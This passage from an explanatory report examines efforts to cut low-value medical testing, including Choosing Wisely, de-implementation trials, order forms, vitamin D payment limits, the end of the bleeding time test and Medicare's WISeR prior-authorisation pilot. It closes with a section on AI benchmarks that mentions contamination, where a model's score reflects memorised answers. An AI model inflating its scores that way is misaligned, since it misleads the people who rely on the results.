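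In a 2022 article summarised by the Lown Institute, the physician Elizabeth Rourke argued that the campaign was ineffective for the same reasons it was popular. Societies chose their own items and nobody enforced them, so joining carried no risk. This seems right, but a stricter campaign might have attracted far fewer societies. The Using Blood Wisely programme suggests a way to combine the two approaches, since doctors first agreed on what was unnecessary and an outside body then gave hospitals a reason to act. Payers can go further, as Ontario did with vitamin D tests.

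The campaign's leaders also wanted to reduce unnecessary care, so judging it only on attitudes would be too generous. Wolfson told Chief Healthcare Executive that fully achieving the campaign's mission would greatly reduce overuse and save nearly $200 billion a year "as a byproduct". The claims studies found no reduction close to that size.

Even a successful programme may save less than it appears to. Levinson and Leis point out that many hospital costs are fixed, so a hospital that does fewer blood tests still has to pay for the laboratory, the machines and most of the staff. If a test costs $20 on average but only $2 of that is for supplies, cancelling 10,000 tests saves $20,000 at first, not $200,000. The hospital saves the rest only if testing falls enough for it to run a smaller laboratory.

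## Experiments in getting clinicians to order less

Published lists such as Choosing Wisely's seem to change little on their own, so researchers have tested more active ways to reduce low-value care. In *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care*, Raudasoja, Parpia and colleagues (2025) gathered 140 randomised trials of these methods among family doctors and other primary care clinicians. In 109 of them, researchers randomised whole practices or other groups rather than individuals.

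Most of the trials were about prescribing. Of the 140, 75 targeted antibiotic use and 42 targeted the use of other drugs, while only 17 dealt with imaging and 15 with laboratory tests. The results may not carry over fully to tests, because a prescription normally needs a doctor's decision, whereas staff do many tests by default.

### Education, feedback and patient information

Each method addresses a different reason for ordering. Educating clinicians, through meetings or printed materials, should help if they don't know that a test is useless. Audit and feedback means measuring how much clinicians order and showing them the result, often beside their peers' results. It can influence doctors who wrongly believe they already follow the advice, and doctors who dislike being outliers. Decision support shows advice on the screen as the doctor places an order, which may help with ordering out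 of habit. Patient education is meant to reduce the number of patients who ask for the test.

Raudasoja and colleagues compared each kind of programme with no programme, and the table shows their results. An odds ratio below 1 means less low-value care.

| Programme | Trials | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician education | 11 | 0.86 | 0.72 to 1.03 |
| Audit and feedback | 6 | 0.82 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
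| Clinician education and decision support | 4 | 0.77 | 0.34 to 1.77 |
| Clinician education, audit and feedback | 20 | 0.73 | 0.63 to 0.84 |
| Patient education | 4 | 0.70 | 0.30 to 1.66 |
| Patient and clinician education | 10 | 0.64 | 0.50 to 0.83 |
| Patient and clinician education, decision support | 3 | 0.61 | 0.36 to 1.04 |
| Patient and clinician education, audit and feedback | 5 | 0.57 | 0.33 to 1.00 |

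Raudasoja and colleagues had moderate confidence in their result for clinician education with audit and feedback, which had an odds ratio of 0.73. If 20% of patients were receiving a useless test, that effect would lower the share to about 15%. They rated the evidence for every other programme as low or very low certainty.

Programmes with more parts seem to work better, but each row of the table comes from different trials. The gap between education alone (0.86) and education with feedback (0.73) could be due to chance. The programmes that included patients have the lowest ratios, but the trials of patient education alone followed people for a median of only 24 days. The evidence that more intensive programmes work better is somewhat stronger. Among the trials of education with feedback, the more intensive programmes had an odds ratio of 0.59 and the less intensive ones 0.82.

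The effects also vary widely around the average. For a new programme of education and feedback, Raudasoja and colleagues expect an odds ratio between 0.41 and 1.30, so it could cut the odds of low-value care by more than half or increase them. If the effects of such programmes follow a bell curve, roughly one in eight would have no effect or increase low-value care.

The result also depended on how researchers randomised. Education with feedback had an odds ratio of 0.65 in trials that randomised groups, but 1.00 (0.87 to 1.15) in trials that randomised individuals. One possible reason is that, when individuals were randomised, doctors in the programme talked to colleagues outside it, which would have improved both sides of the trial and hidden the effect. But trials that randomise few groups can start with an imbalance between the two sides. Raudasoja and colleagues rated the credibility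 of this difference as low.

### Changing how doctors place an order

Hospitals can also make a useless test harder to order. *Effectiveness and mechanisms of interventions to reduce low-value thyroid function tests* (Pioch, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2026) reviews 47 studies of attempts to reduce thyroid blood testing. It separates "soft" methods, such as education, guidelines, reminders and feedback, from "structural" ones, which change the ordering system or the funding.

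The most common structural method was to change the order form, for example by making doctors request a test specifically instead of ticking a box. Other methods were on-screen alerts and reflex testing, in which the laboratory measures one hormone first and runs further tests only if the result is abnormal. These methods don't depend on persuasion, since a doctor who never reads the guideline will still use the new form.

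The 47 studies covered 54 programmes. Testing changed in the intended direction in 52 of them, and by at least 20% in 40. Among the purely structural programmes, 74% had an effect of at least 20%, compared with 47% of the purely soft ones.

These results are probably too favourable, because 33 of the studies had no control group. According to Pioch and colleagues' figures, the number of tests, or spending on them, fell by at least 20% in 26 of the 43 programmes in non-randomised studies. None of the five programmes in randomised trials had a reported fall that large, although one trial did not report the size of its effect. However, four of those five programmes were soft, so the randomised trials provide little evidence about how much a new order form can achieve.

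An Israeli study, *The effectiveness of interventions to improve laboratory requesting patterns*, provides better evidence on forms. It found that a new version of an electronic order form cut orders for the targeted tests by 31% to 41% compared with the month before. Orders for control tests changed by no more than 3%, so a general drop in testing can't explain the result. The researchers followed the orders for only four months after the change.

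Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, reviewed 50 studies of software tools. Some studies examined more than one tool:

| Tool | Studies | Less low-value care | Mixed results | No effect | No statistical test or no figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts | 28 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Order sets and lists of favourite orders | 13 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
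| Templates for clinical notes | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Messaging and other team tools | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Nguyen and colleagues report success rates from 17% for team tools to 50% for templates. The low figure for team tools is mostly due to the four studies that did not test their results. Excluding all such studies, alerts succeeded in 12 of 22 studies (55%) and order sets in 5 of 11 (45%), so no tool clearly stands out. Researchers also seldom tested an alert alone. The alert programmes used an average of 4.7 methods, often including education or feedback, and any of these could have produced the improvement.

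### Showing doctors the price

Doctors often don't know what a test costs, so some hospitals have tried showing them the price when they order it. *Effect of a Price Transparency Intervention in the Electronic Health Record* (Sedrak, Myers and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of this at three Philadelphia hospitals. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *PRICE Trial*, the researchers picked 60 expensive, frequently ordered laboratory tests and showed Medicare fees for a randomly chosen half. The same doctors ordered tests from both halves, so differences between doctors could not distort the comparison.

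The trial covered 98,529 patients over two years, one before the prices appeared and one after. Doctors did not order significantly fewer of the tests with prices. The number of those tests that laboratories performed rose slightly relative to tests without prices, by 0.08 per patient per day (margin of error 0.03 to 0.12), or about one extra test per patient every 12 or 13 days.

Daud and England (2017), in *Price transparency in electronic health records not linked to changes*, report that orders fell slightly for the most expensive tests and for patients in intensive care, but rose for the cheapest tests. Seeing a low price may make doctors less concerned about ordering a test. Sedrak and colleagues, quoted in G2 Intelligence's *Value of Price Transparency Questioned*, offer another explanation, which is that showing prices with every order, including appropriate ones, may have weakened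 their effect on unnecessary orders.

Other studies found small reductions. *Laboratory Demand Management Strategies* reports that in a study of American primary care doctors, orders fell significantly for 5 of the 27 tests shown with prices. Chance alone would produce only one or two such results, so the prices probably had a real effect on some of the tests. *The effect of displaying laboratory test prices on physicians' ordering behaviour*, a review of European studies, found that on average the number of tests fell by about 9.5% and their cost by about 18%. But it included few studies and could not show whether patients' care suffered.

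Prices also seem poorly suited to the problem. A price doesn't show whether a test will help the patient, and many low-value tests are cheap even if the care cascades that follow them are expensive.

### A pilot at three Michigan hospitals

Mott, Greene and colleagues (2025), in *Right-Sizing Testing Before Elective Surgery for Patients With Low Risk*, combined several of these methods at three hospitals in Michigan. Earlier research there had found that 52% of patients had at least one low-value test before a low-risk operation, with rates ranging from under 20% at some hospitals to over 80% at others. Mott and colleagues matched each part of their programme to a known obstacle:

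| Obstacle | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Clinicians overestimate how often testing prevents complications | Education about the tests' costs, harms and effect on treatment |
| Staff order tests out of habit or from old protocols | Reminders and other decision support |
| Influential clinicians may oppose the change | Meetings to agree on new local rules |
| Staff may slip back into old habits | Regular feedback, with a comparison to the rest of the state |
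| Hospitals earn money from testing | Payments for low or falling rates of testing |

The research team visited each hospital, coached its staff and reviewed its testing data with them. Each hospital then wrote its own protocol. The pilot ran from March to August 2024 and covered 203 fairly healthy patients who had a gallbladder removed, a hernia repaired or a breast lump taken out. The team counted blood and urine tests, electrocardiograms, chest X-rays and several other tests in the 30 days before surgery.

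| Months of the pilot | Patients tested | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |
| 3–4 | 25 of 66 | 37.9% |
| 5–6 | 25 of 62 | 40.3% |

The fall of about 28 percentage points is too large to be luck alone, but with so few patients, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 12 to 44 points. One hospital supplied 164 of the 203 patients. The hospital with the largest fall supplied only 19, or about six every two months, so a single patient could change its rate by about 16 points.

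It is also unclear how much of the fall the programme caused. There was no control group, and hospitals could join only if they tested at least half of such patients, so some may have joined at a temporary peak. All three hospitals were in schemes funded by the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan, which rewarded them for taking part in efforts to reduce testing and for succeeding. Payment alone may not be enough, since in earlier work some Michigan hospitals in such a scheme cut testing sharply and others did not. But we can't tell from the pilot how much of the fall was due to the coaching and how much to the money.

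Mott and colleagues also interviewed nine staff, who described the comparison with other hospitals as especially motivating. "No one wants to be the worst," one said. Another explained that staff hadn't realised they were testing too much. But some nurses kept ordering tests out of habit after the rules changed, and staff had to work around old automatic prompts to order them. The team had dealt mainly with one quality manager at each hospital, and some of the clinicians it hoped to influence didn't know about every part of the programme.

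The pilot was mainly meant to show that hospitals could carry out the programme, and all three completed every stage on time. Mott and colleagues plan to follow it with a stepped-wedge trial across Michigan, in which every hospital eventually gets the programme but starts on a randomly chosen date, so hospitals still waiting serve as controls. If the insurer's payments apply equally to hospitals that have started and those still waiting, the trial should show what the rest of the programme adds.

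### Smarter Care Virginia

A much larger programme in Virginia was also supposed to be a stepped-wedge trial. The Virginia Center for Health Innovation, a non-profit, recruited six health systems with nearly 7,000 clinicians. It gave the systems money, training and reports that compared clinicians' use of nine low-value services with their peers' use. Three of the services were kinds of testing before surgery, and others included heart screening, early scans for back pain and opioids for back pain.

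The pandemic delayed the programme, so all six systems started together in September 2020 and the researchers gave up randomisation, according to the study's registration, UCLA's *Smarter Care Virginia, Examining Low-Value Care in Virginia*. They compared the six with other Virginia systems instead.

Mafi and colleagues published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2026. Levin-Scherz (2026) reports in *A quality improvement program in Virginia reduced low-value care* that the study covered about 4.5 million patients from 2019 to 2022. The share who received any of the nine services fell in both the six systems and 12 comparison systems, but it fell by 1.1 percentage points more in the six systems. This was a relative reduction of 10.4%, which implies that about 9.5% of patients received such a service instead of 10.6%.

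That is a smaller reduction than the roughly 23% that Raudasoja and colleagues estimate for education with feedback. Large programmes often do less well than small trials, where researchers can give each practice more attention. Some of the testing was also beyond the control of the doctors who received the reports. According to the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA), primary care doctors told the head of the Virginia centre that standing orders required their hospitals' surgical teams to do such tests before operations.

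Even the 10.4% may not all be due to the programme. The six systems volunteered, so their leaders may have cared more about low-value care from the start. The pandemic could also explain some of the difference. *Increased spending on low-value care during the COVID-19 pandemic in Virginia*, a separate study of 11 services, found that low-value use in 2021 was 7% higher than before the pandemic. When use is changing that much, two groups of hospitals could differ by several percent merely because use returned to normal sooner in one of them.

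The programme did not significantly change total spending, but the expected saving was small. AJMC's *New statewide pilot in Virginia aims to reduce low-value care* reports that 2.07 million unnecessary services in Virginia cost $747 million in 2017, or about $360 each. If 11 fewer patients in every 1,000 received one such service, the saving would average about $4 per patient, too little to detect among the other costs of care.

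Adverse events did not change significantly either. The programme changed care for too few people to fully support the claim by Echols (2026), in *Cardinal Conversation*, that it shows health systems can cut unnecessary procedures without risking patients' safety. Even if the programme had harmed one in 20 of the patients who went without a service, it would have added only five or six adverse events per 10,000 patients overall.

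### Whether reductions last

The trials that Raudasoja and colleagues gathered had a median follow-up of 287 days. In the thyroid studies, researchers tracked testing for an average of 14 months after the change began. Few researchers have followed clinicians long enough to see whether they return to old habits, as Niven and colleagues expect.

Seven of the 140 trials measured results both before and after the one-year mark. The later effect was about the same in four, weaker in two, and stronger in one. Raudasoja and colleagues conclude that the length of follow-up probably matters little. Seven trials are weak evidence for that, and a later measurement shows a lasting change in habits only if the feedback or reminders have stopped by then. Pioch and colleagues include one long follow-up, of a Swedish education programme that researchers described in 1999 and revisited in 2009. The difference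 in doctors' choice of thyroid tests was still in the intended direction but was not statistically significant.

How long an effect lasts can decide whether a programme is worth its cost. Suppose a programme cuts low-value care by 23%, and after it ends the effect halves every year. The total amount of care avoided from then on is

0.23 / ln 2 = 0.33

of a year's low-value care, or about four months' worth. If the effect did not fade, the hospital would avoid that much in less than 18 months and continue to benefit afterwards. A programme that relies on coaching and regular reports would have to be fairly cheap to justify itself if its effect fades so quickly. But Raudasoja, Falkenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized controlled trials in de-implementation research*, found that only 20 of 227 trials reported what the programme cost.

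Changing an order form may have a longer-lasting effect than teaching clinicians, because the form works without anyone having to remember the advice. The old prompts in Michigan show that software that encourages testing also has a lasting effect, so hospitals have to find and remove those prompts too.

### Whether useful tests disappear too

Most of the trials could not show whether doctors gave up the right tests. Of the 140 primary care trials, 122 measured the total volume of care and only 37 measured low-value care specifically. Suppose a clinic orders 1,000 tests, 300 of them useless, and a programme cuts the total by 100. The 100 missing tests could all be useless, or they could include about 70 useful ones if doctors cut at random.

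Even a small share of useful tests among those lost can matter. If u is that share, B is the benefit of a useful test and H is the harm of a useless one, a reduction helps patients overall only when

u × B < (1 − u) × H

If 5% of the tests that clinicians stopped ordering would have been useful, the reduction does more good than harm only if a useful test's benefit is less than 19 times a useless test's harm. The benefit could easily exceed that for a test that occasionally finds a treatable cancer.

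The few trials that checked for harm are fairly reassuring. Seventeen of the 140 measured appropriate care, and only one found a possible decrease. None of the 14 that reported health outcomes found harm, but half of those counted only repeat consultations or emergency visits, which could miss a disease that develops slowly.

Stronger measures may carry more risk. In 2026 Medicare began requiring approval for certain procedures in six states. Levin-Scherz's *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (2026) reports that within six months, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. These reductions are larger than the one in Virginia, but the companies that review the requests earn more when they refuse more, so they have a reason to refuse useful care too.

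When some patients benefit from a practice, the risk of losing useful tests is a good reason to reduce it rather than end it. But the 2022 review found that 115 of the 227 trials targeted care because evidence suggested it had little or no benefit, and none tried to end a practice.

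## What happened when payers or laboratories withdrew a test

Payers can delist a test and laboratories can refuse to run it, which can end all or most of its use without persuading the doctors who order it. Several governments stopped paying for vitamin D tests in most patients, and hospital laboratories stopped running the bleeding time test altogether. The case against both tests came from reviews of existing studies rather than a randomised trial of testing, so neither withdrawal was a medical reversal.

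### Vitamin D screening in Ontario

Ontario's laboratories ran 24 times as many vitamin D tests in 2009 as in 2004. In February 2010 a provincial committee reviewed the evidence and advised against testing people at average risk. In August the government proposed to cover the test only for patients who had conditions such as osteoporosis or kidney disease, or who took drugs that affect vitamin D. The rule took effect in December. Other patients could still pay for the test themselves.

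Henderson, Bouck and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Payment Changes and Choosing Wisely Recommendations*, compared Ontario with two American groups, patients of the veterans' health system and people insured through an employer, whose payers made no such change. The researchers counted a vitamin D test as low-value if an adult under 65 had it within 30 days of a primary care visit and the previous year's claims showed no condition that might justify it.

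They also tracked T3, a thyroid test that doctors don't need for monitoring an underactive thyroid. Choosing Wisely advised against both tests in the United States in 2013 and in Canada in October 2014, but none of the three systems stopped paying for T3.

In January 2011, just after payment ended, low-value vitamin D testing in Ontario was 92.7% lower than a year earlier. The changes after the advice were much smaller:

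| Group | Low-value vitamin D tests per 100 visits, early 2010 | Same, 2014–2015 | Vitamin D tests after the advice, against the earlier trend | T3 tests after the advice, against the earlier trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ontario | 2.17 | 0.61 | 4.5% fewer | No clear change |
| US veterans | 2.25 | 4.36 | 13.8% fewer | No clear change |
| Privately insured Americans | 2.07 | 2.40 | 14.0% fewer | 3.0% more |

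The T3 results suggest that advice on its own can fail completely. They can't show what would have happened in Ontario without the payment cut, because the data begin in 2012.

### How large the effects really were

Henderson and colleagues used an interrupted time series to estimate the effect of the advice as a share of the rate expected from the earlier trend:

effect = (observed rate − expected rate) / expected rate

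Among veterans, their results imply an expected rate of about 4.93 tests per 100 visits and an observed rate of 4.25, a reduction of 13.8% (0.68 / 4.93). But veterans were still having nearly twice as many low-value tests as in early 2010, because growth had only slowed, from 17% a year to 8%.

This estimate assumes that testing would otherwise have kept growing by 17% a year, but such rapid growth often slows on its own. The study also had no comparison group of American doctors who did not receive the advice, so the estimated effect of Choosing Wisely would include the effect of anything else that discouraged vitamin D tests around 2013.

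The 92.7% fall has a different weakness, because its size depends on which months are compared. The data began only 11 months before Ontario's cut, too short a period to establish a trend, so the researchers compared January 2011 with January 2010. When they compared November 2011 with November 2010, the fall was 67.2%, because testing had already dropped by November 2010.

Most of the fall may have come before payment stopped. Low-value testing in November 2011 was probably 0.2 to 0.3 tests per 100 visits, judging by its later level and growth. If that was 67.2% lower than a year before, the rate in November 2010 was between 0.6 and 0.9, down from 2.17 in the first half of 2010. The committee's February advice is an unlikely cause, since testing from January to June averaged almost as much as in January alone. The government's August proposal fits the timing better, because it told doctors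 and laboratories that payment was likely to end.

The American results are a better guide to the effect of advice than the 4.5% in Ontario. The Choosing Wisely advice came almost four years after Ontario's cut, when few low-value tests were left, and the data ended eight months later. In the United States, the advice was associated with 0.68 fewer tests per 100 visits among veterans and 0.41 fewer among privately insured people, compared with 2.1 fewer after Ontario's cut.

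The American groups also help show how much of Ontario's reduction lasted. If Ontario's low-value testing had grown as it did among privately insured Americans, it would have reached about 2.5 tests per 100 visits by 2014–2015, or about 4.2 if it had grown as it did among veterans. The actual rate was 0.61, which is 76% to 85% lower.

Even this may overstate the change. The Ontario figures come from the public plan's claims, which would not include tests that patients paid for. Doctors also had a new reason to record a condition that qualified the patient for a free test, and recording one would have removed that visit from the count. Henderson and colleagues could not separate changes in testing from changes in coding.

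The reduction was also shrinking. Low-value testing in Ontario grew by 30% a year after the cut and by 25% a year after the Choosing Wisely advice. At 25% a year, it would have returned to its early 2010 level by about 2020. The data end in June 2015, so they can't show whether it did.

### Order forms in Alberta and Denmark

Alberta introduced a special order form for vitamin D tests in April 2015. A working group that included the province's doctors and laboratories had considered education and feedback but chose the form because it was easier to introduce and such restrictions tend to work better. Laboratories accepted a request only if the doctor had ticked one of the five reasons listed on the form: metabolic bone disease, abnormal blood calcium, malabsorption, chronic kidney disease or chronic liver disease.

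Over the next year, laboratories ran 29,525 vitamin D tests, 91.4% fewer than the 342,477 expected from earlier trends. The study had no control group, but the monthly total dropped from about 28,000 to 2,290 as soon as the form came in, and it's hard to think of another explanation.

Alberta's figure is more reliable than Ontario's because it includes every test the laboratories ran, whatever diagnosis the doctor recorded. It also can't have missed many privately paid tests, because Alberta did not let patients buy the test. The campaign's provincial organisers thought it wrong to charge people for something that wouldn't help them.

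A pop-up form in Denmark had a much smaller effect. From January 2017, general practitioners had to choose one of six reasons on the form before requesting a vitamin D test. *A compulsory pop-up form reduces the number of vitamin D requests* reports that requests fell by 25%, using the island of Bornholm, which did not have the form, as a control. The reasons included low sun exposure and skeletal pain. Doctors could also choose "Other" and type in a reason, and nobody checked their answers.

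The reasons accepted for testing probably explain much of the difference. An office worker with an aching back could qualify under the Danish form, but a doctor in Alberta would have had to claim that the same patient had a disease.

### The long decline of the bleeding time test

The bleeding time test measures how long a small cut takes to stop bleeding. The French physician Milian described it in 1901, using wounds in the fingertips. In 1910 Duke used small cuts in the earlobe and found that patients with few platelets, the cell fragments that plug a wound, bled longer. Later versions used a forearm cut of a standard size.

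*Bleeding Time* (Van Cott and Laposata, 2001) describes the final version of the bleeding time test, in which a technologist put a blood pressure cuff on the patient's arm, made a cut and blotted the blood every 30 seconds. Doctors used the test to look for platelet disorders and to predict which patients would bleed heavily during surgery. But the result also depended on the thickness and temperature of the skin, the direction of the cut and who made it.

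In 1990 Rodgers and Levin reviewed 862 publications on the bleeding time test, 664 of which contained original data. According to *The Bleeding Time Test in 2024* (2024), they concluded that the test did not usefully predict bleeding in surgery and was poor at showing who had taken aspirin, which prolongs bleeding. But they expected it to remain widely used for diagnosing inherited platelet disorders.

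The test could also harm patients. It often left a scar, and an abnormal result could lead to more tests, a postponed operation or a longer hospital stay.

Eight years later, two American pathologists' societies took a similar position in *The Preoperative Bleeding Time Test Lacks Clinical Benefit* (Peterson, Hayes and colleagues, 1998). They held that the test should not be routine before surgery. A normal result did not rule out heavy bleeding, and the best way to predict bleeding was to ask about the patient's medical and family history. The societies still accepted the test as part of the assessment if that history suggested a bleeding disorder.

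A hospital at the University of Utah went further and dropped the test completely. Lehman, Blaylock and colleagues (2001), in *Discontinuation of the Bleeding Time Test without Detectable Adverse Clinical Impact*, then looked for signs that doctors or patients missed it. If doctors had needed the information, they might have ordered other platelet tests instead, or given more platelets or more of a drug called DDAVP that reduces bleeding. None of these increased:

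| Measure | Five months before | Five months after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platelet-aggregation tests | 9 | 9 |
| Doses of DDAVP | 24 | 10 |
| Platelet transfusions | No significant change | |

Bleeding complications did not rise significantly either, and the doctors interviewed said they had not postponed procedures or changed how they prepared for them. But the study covered one hospital and had no control group, and because serious bleeding is uncommon, five months may have been too short to detect a small increase. The study is still useful because, unlike the vitamin D studies, it checked whether doctors had replaced the test with something else.

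Other laboratories took much longer to drop the bleeding time test. Van Cott and Laposata wrote in 2001 that its use was declining and that some institutions had eliminated it. Prince Edward Island's provincial laboratory ended it only on 1 March 2013. Fesser (2013) told the island's doctors about two weeks beforehand, in *Bleeding Time (BT) Test to Be Discontinued*. Alberta Health Services' *Discontinuation of Bleeding Time testing at Medicine Hat Regional Hospital* (2015) gave staff one day's notice that the test would end on 10 April 2015, 25 years after Rodgers and Levin's review.

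By 2024 the bleeding time test was no longer part of everyday practice. Newer tests have partly replaced it, including one in which a machine measures how quickly platelets block a small opening. *The Bleeding Time Test in 2024* notes that the machine test works less well for some disorders and that doctors still lack a reliable test of bleeding risk for people having surgery. Laboratories were therefore willing to give up the bleeding time without a fully satisfactory substitute.

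### Why a laboratory can succeed where advice fails

Doctors decide individually whether to follow advice against a test, and those who are not convinced can keep ordering it. A laboratory can stop the test for all of them by refusing to run it, because every order has to go through the laboratory.

Laboratories are also easier to organise than doctors. Only three laboratories in Alberta ran vitamin D tests, so the new form required three organisations to cooperate rather than thousands of doctors. In a survey of the province's primary care physicians, only 45% had said that special forms for certain tests were acceptable, but the form still worked because the laboratories did not need the rest to agree.

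The bleeding time test was especially easy to end because a technologist had to perform it at the bedside. When a hospital stops running a blood test, its doctors can often send samples to another laboratory, but the bleeding time test has no sample to send. Fritsma Factor, a website that answers questions about blood-clotting tests, says that laboratory staff had trouble convincing surgeons to stop ordering the test. Once the staff stopped performing it, surgeons could no longer have it done in that hospital, even if they disagreed.

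But a laboratory also needs a reason to act. Hospital laboratories had several reasons to drop this test, which took up to half an hour of a technologist's time and gave unreliable results. In Medicine Hat, staff did it so rarely that they struggled to stay skilled at it. A commercial laboratory that earns a fee for every vitamin D test has no such reason to stop, so a payer may have to force the change.

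The withdrawal in Medicine Hat achieved little because orders had been falling for years and doctors there had already mostly stopped ordering the test. Earlier withdrawals like Utah's are better evidence that a laboratory can end a test that doctors still want.

### What withdrawal can cost patients

Alberta's success may have come at the expense of people who needed a vitamin D test. The share of tests that remains after a restriction is

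R = e × k + (1 − e) × l

where e is the share of earlier tests that were justified, k is the share of those justified tests that patients still get, and l is the share of unjustified tests that continue.

In Alberta, R was 29,525 / 342,477, or 8.6%. By one estimate, about a quarter of the vitamin D tests ordered by Australian general practitioners had an obvious clinical reason. If the same share of Alberta's tests was justified, patients kept at most 0.086 / 0.25, or about a third, of the justified tests. This maximum assumes that every unjustified test disappeared (l = 0).

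This is a warning rather than an estimate of harm, because Alberta's list of reasons for testing included only diseases, whereas Australia's also includes a high risk of deficiency. But neither the Alberta study nor Henderson and colleagues' Ontario study measured whether patients with a listed disease were still getting the test. In Gavin's *Carrots Plus Sticks*, Eve Kerr, the senior author of the Ontario study, says that restricting payment is sometimes "too blunt an approach" and could lead to too little testing.

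MEDEC (2010), the trade association for Canada's medical device industry, raised a similar objection before Ontario's cut. It complained that patients would have to pay for the test to get the diagnosis that made it free. This matters less for osteoporosis and kidney disease, which doctors diagnose mainly with other tests. It matters more for someone whose only problem is a lack of vitamin D, but a doctor who suspects this can recommend a cheap supplement without testing.

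MEDEC also predicted that the cut would eventually raise costs and deaths. Its members had money at stake and it offered little evidence, but Henderson and colleagues did not measure patients' health, so their study can't rule this out. MEDEC wanted the province to keep paying whenever a doctor judged the test necessary. That would have protected patients with unusual needs, but it would probably also have preserved most of the useless testing, as the "Other" option may have done in Denmark.

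Letting people pay privately for the test is a compromise that may reduce opposition from those who disagree with the decision, but people who need the test and can't afford it go without. The public system may also still pay for the care cascade that follows an abnormal result.

Withdrawing a test is less risky when almost nobody needs it. A laboratory that drops a test completely doesn't have to decide who qualifies, and doctors have no reason to change a patient's recorded diagnosis to get the test. Laboratories could drop the bleeding time test because doctors had better ways to assess patients for nearly all its uses. Vitamin D tests still help some people, so a complete ban would have been much harder to justify.

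### National reviews in Australia and England

Restricting payment for a test may not reduce its use for long. In Australia, the rate of vitamin D testing rose nearly 100-fold between 2000 and 2011. After reviewing the evidence, the government limited payment in November 2014 to people with a clinical reason for the test or a high risk of deficiency. According to *Factors Associated with Vitamin D Testing*, testing fell immediately but had returned to its earlier level by late 2016.

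The rule does not seem to have directed the test to the right people either. About three quarters of the tests ordered by general practitioners had no obvious clinical reason, and the share of results that showed a deficiency fell after the rule came in. If doctors had concentrated on high-risk patients, that share should have risen. Australia's criteria may have been too loose, or doctors may have learned that few people checked whether a patient met them.

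Australia then reviewed its whole schedule, the list of services its public insurance pays for. Between 2015 and 2020, a taskforce of doctors and other experts examined more than 5,700 items. In 2016 the government removed a first group of 23 that the taskforce considered obsolete. Removing an obsolete item is easier than restricting a popular one, because fewer doctors and patients will object, but it prevents a smaller amount of useless care.

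England's national programme, Evidence-Based Interventions, issues guidance to the local bodies that pay for care. Its first list took effect in 2019 and covered 17 treatments. A second list, published in 2020, also included tests, such as electrocardiograms and chest X-rays before surgery. The guidance is a stronger measure than Choosing Wisely because its recipients control the money, but weaker than Ontario's cut because they have to apply it themselves.

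*Reducing vitamin D requests in a primary care cohort* describes a local effort in Leicestershire, England, where requests for vitamin D tests had risen by 61%, from 63,940 in 2013 to 102,970 in 2017.

### Medicare's WISeR model

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, the American approval programme that cut spinal steroid injections by about 15%, began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It is due to run until the end of 2031. WISeR does not delist any services. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Medicare's coverage rules stay the same, and private companies check whether each request for approval meets them. Doctors can skip the request, but a company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

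WISeR covers no laboratory tests or scans. The services in CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider and Supplier Operational Guide* (2026) are almost all treatments, such as nerve stimulators, skin substitutes and spinal operations. One category is called "Diagnosis and Treatment of Impotence", but the only three procedure codes listed under it in AUA's *WISeR Model Operational Guide for Providers and Suppliers* are for penile implants. The service closest to a test is an examination of a sedated patient's airway, which doctors use when considering a nerve stimulator for sleep apnoea. Its code appears in a list from the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA).

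The programme is still useful evidence about the risks of restricting care. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that the reductions were larger in the first three months than in the next three. Doctors may have delayed some procedures while they learned the new process, or later learned how to word a successful request. The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

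Some of the refused care appears to have been necessary. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of government records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS. The records include reports of delays, denials and harm to patients. They show that serious problems occurred, but not how often a refusal was wrong.

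As safeguards, CMS requires a clinician to review every refusal, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. But Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that within three months of the launch, CMS had written to four of the six companies about problems such as backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials.

In July 2026, Senate Democrats forced a vote on ending WISeR, but Republicans defeated the attempt along party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Ontario's government also faced objections, but it had to defend one rule that applied to everyone. WISeR's reviewers decide on each patient separately, so any refusal can become a story about a particular person who went without care.

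Reviewing every request also makes little sense for cheap tests such as electrocardiograms, because paying a company to examine each patient's records could use up much of the saving. A general rule like Ontario's or an order form like Alberta's costs very little per extra test.

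## AI evaluations that have stopped giving information

Developers compare AI models mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks become less informative with use, unlike a blood test, which works just as well however many people have already had it. This happens because developers work to raise their models' scores, and because the questions and answers spread online and end up in the text that models learn from.

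### How a benchmark loses its use

The most familiar problem is saturation, when leading models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. Another is contamination, when a benchmark's items or answers appear in a model's training data, so the model's score may reflect memory rather than ability.

Benchmarks can also have wrong answer keys. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark from 2020. If all of those errors were wrong keys, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 93.5%, and a model that had memorised the key would beat it. Researchers are still finding such errors. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a December 2026 study that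 ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions. The models' shared answer was correct in 61 of the 69 disputed cases.

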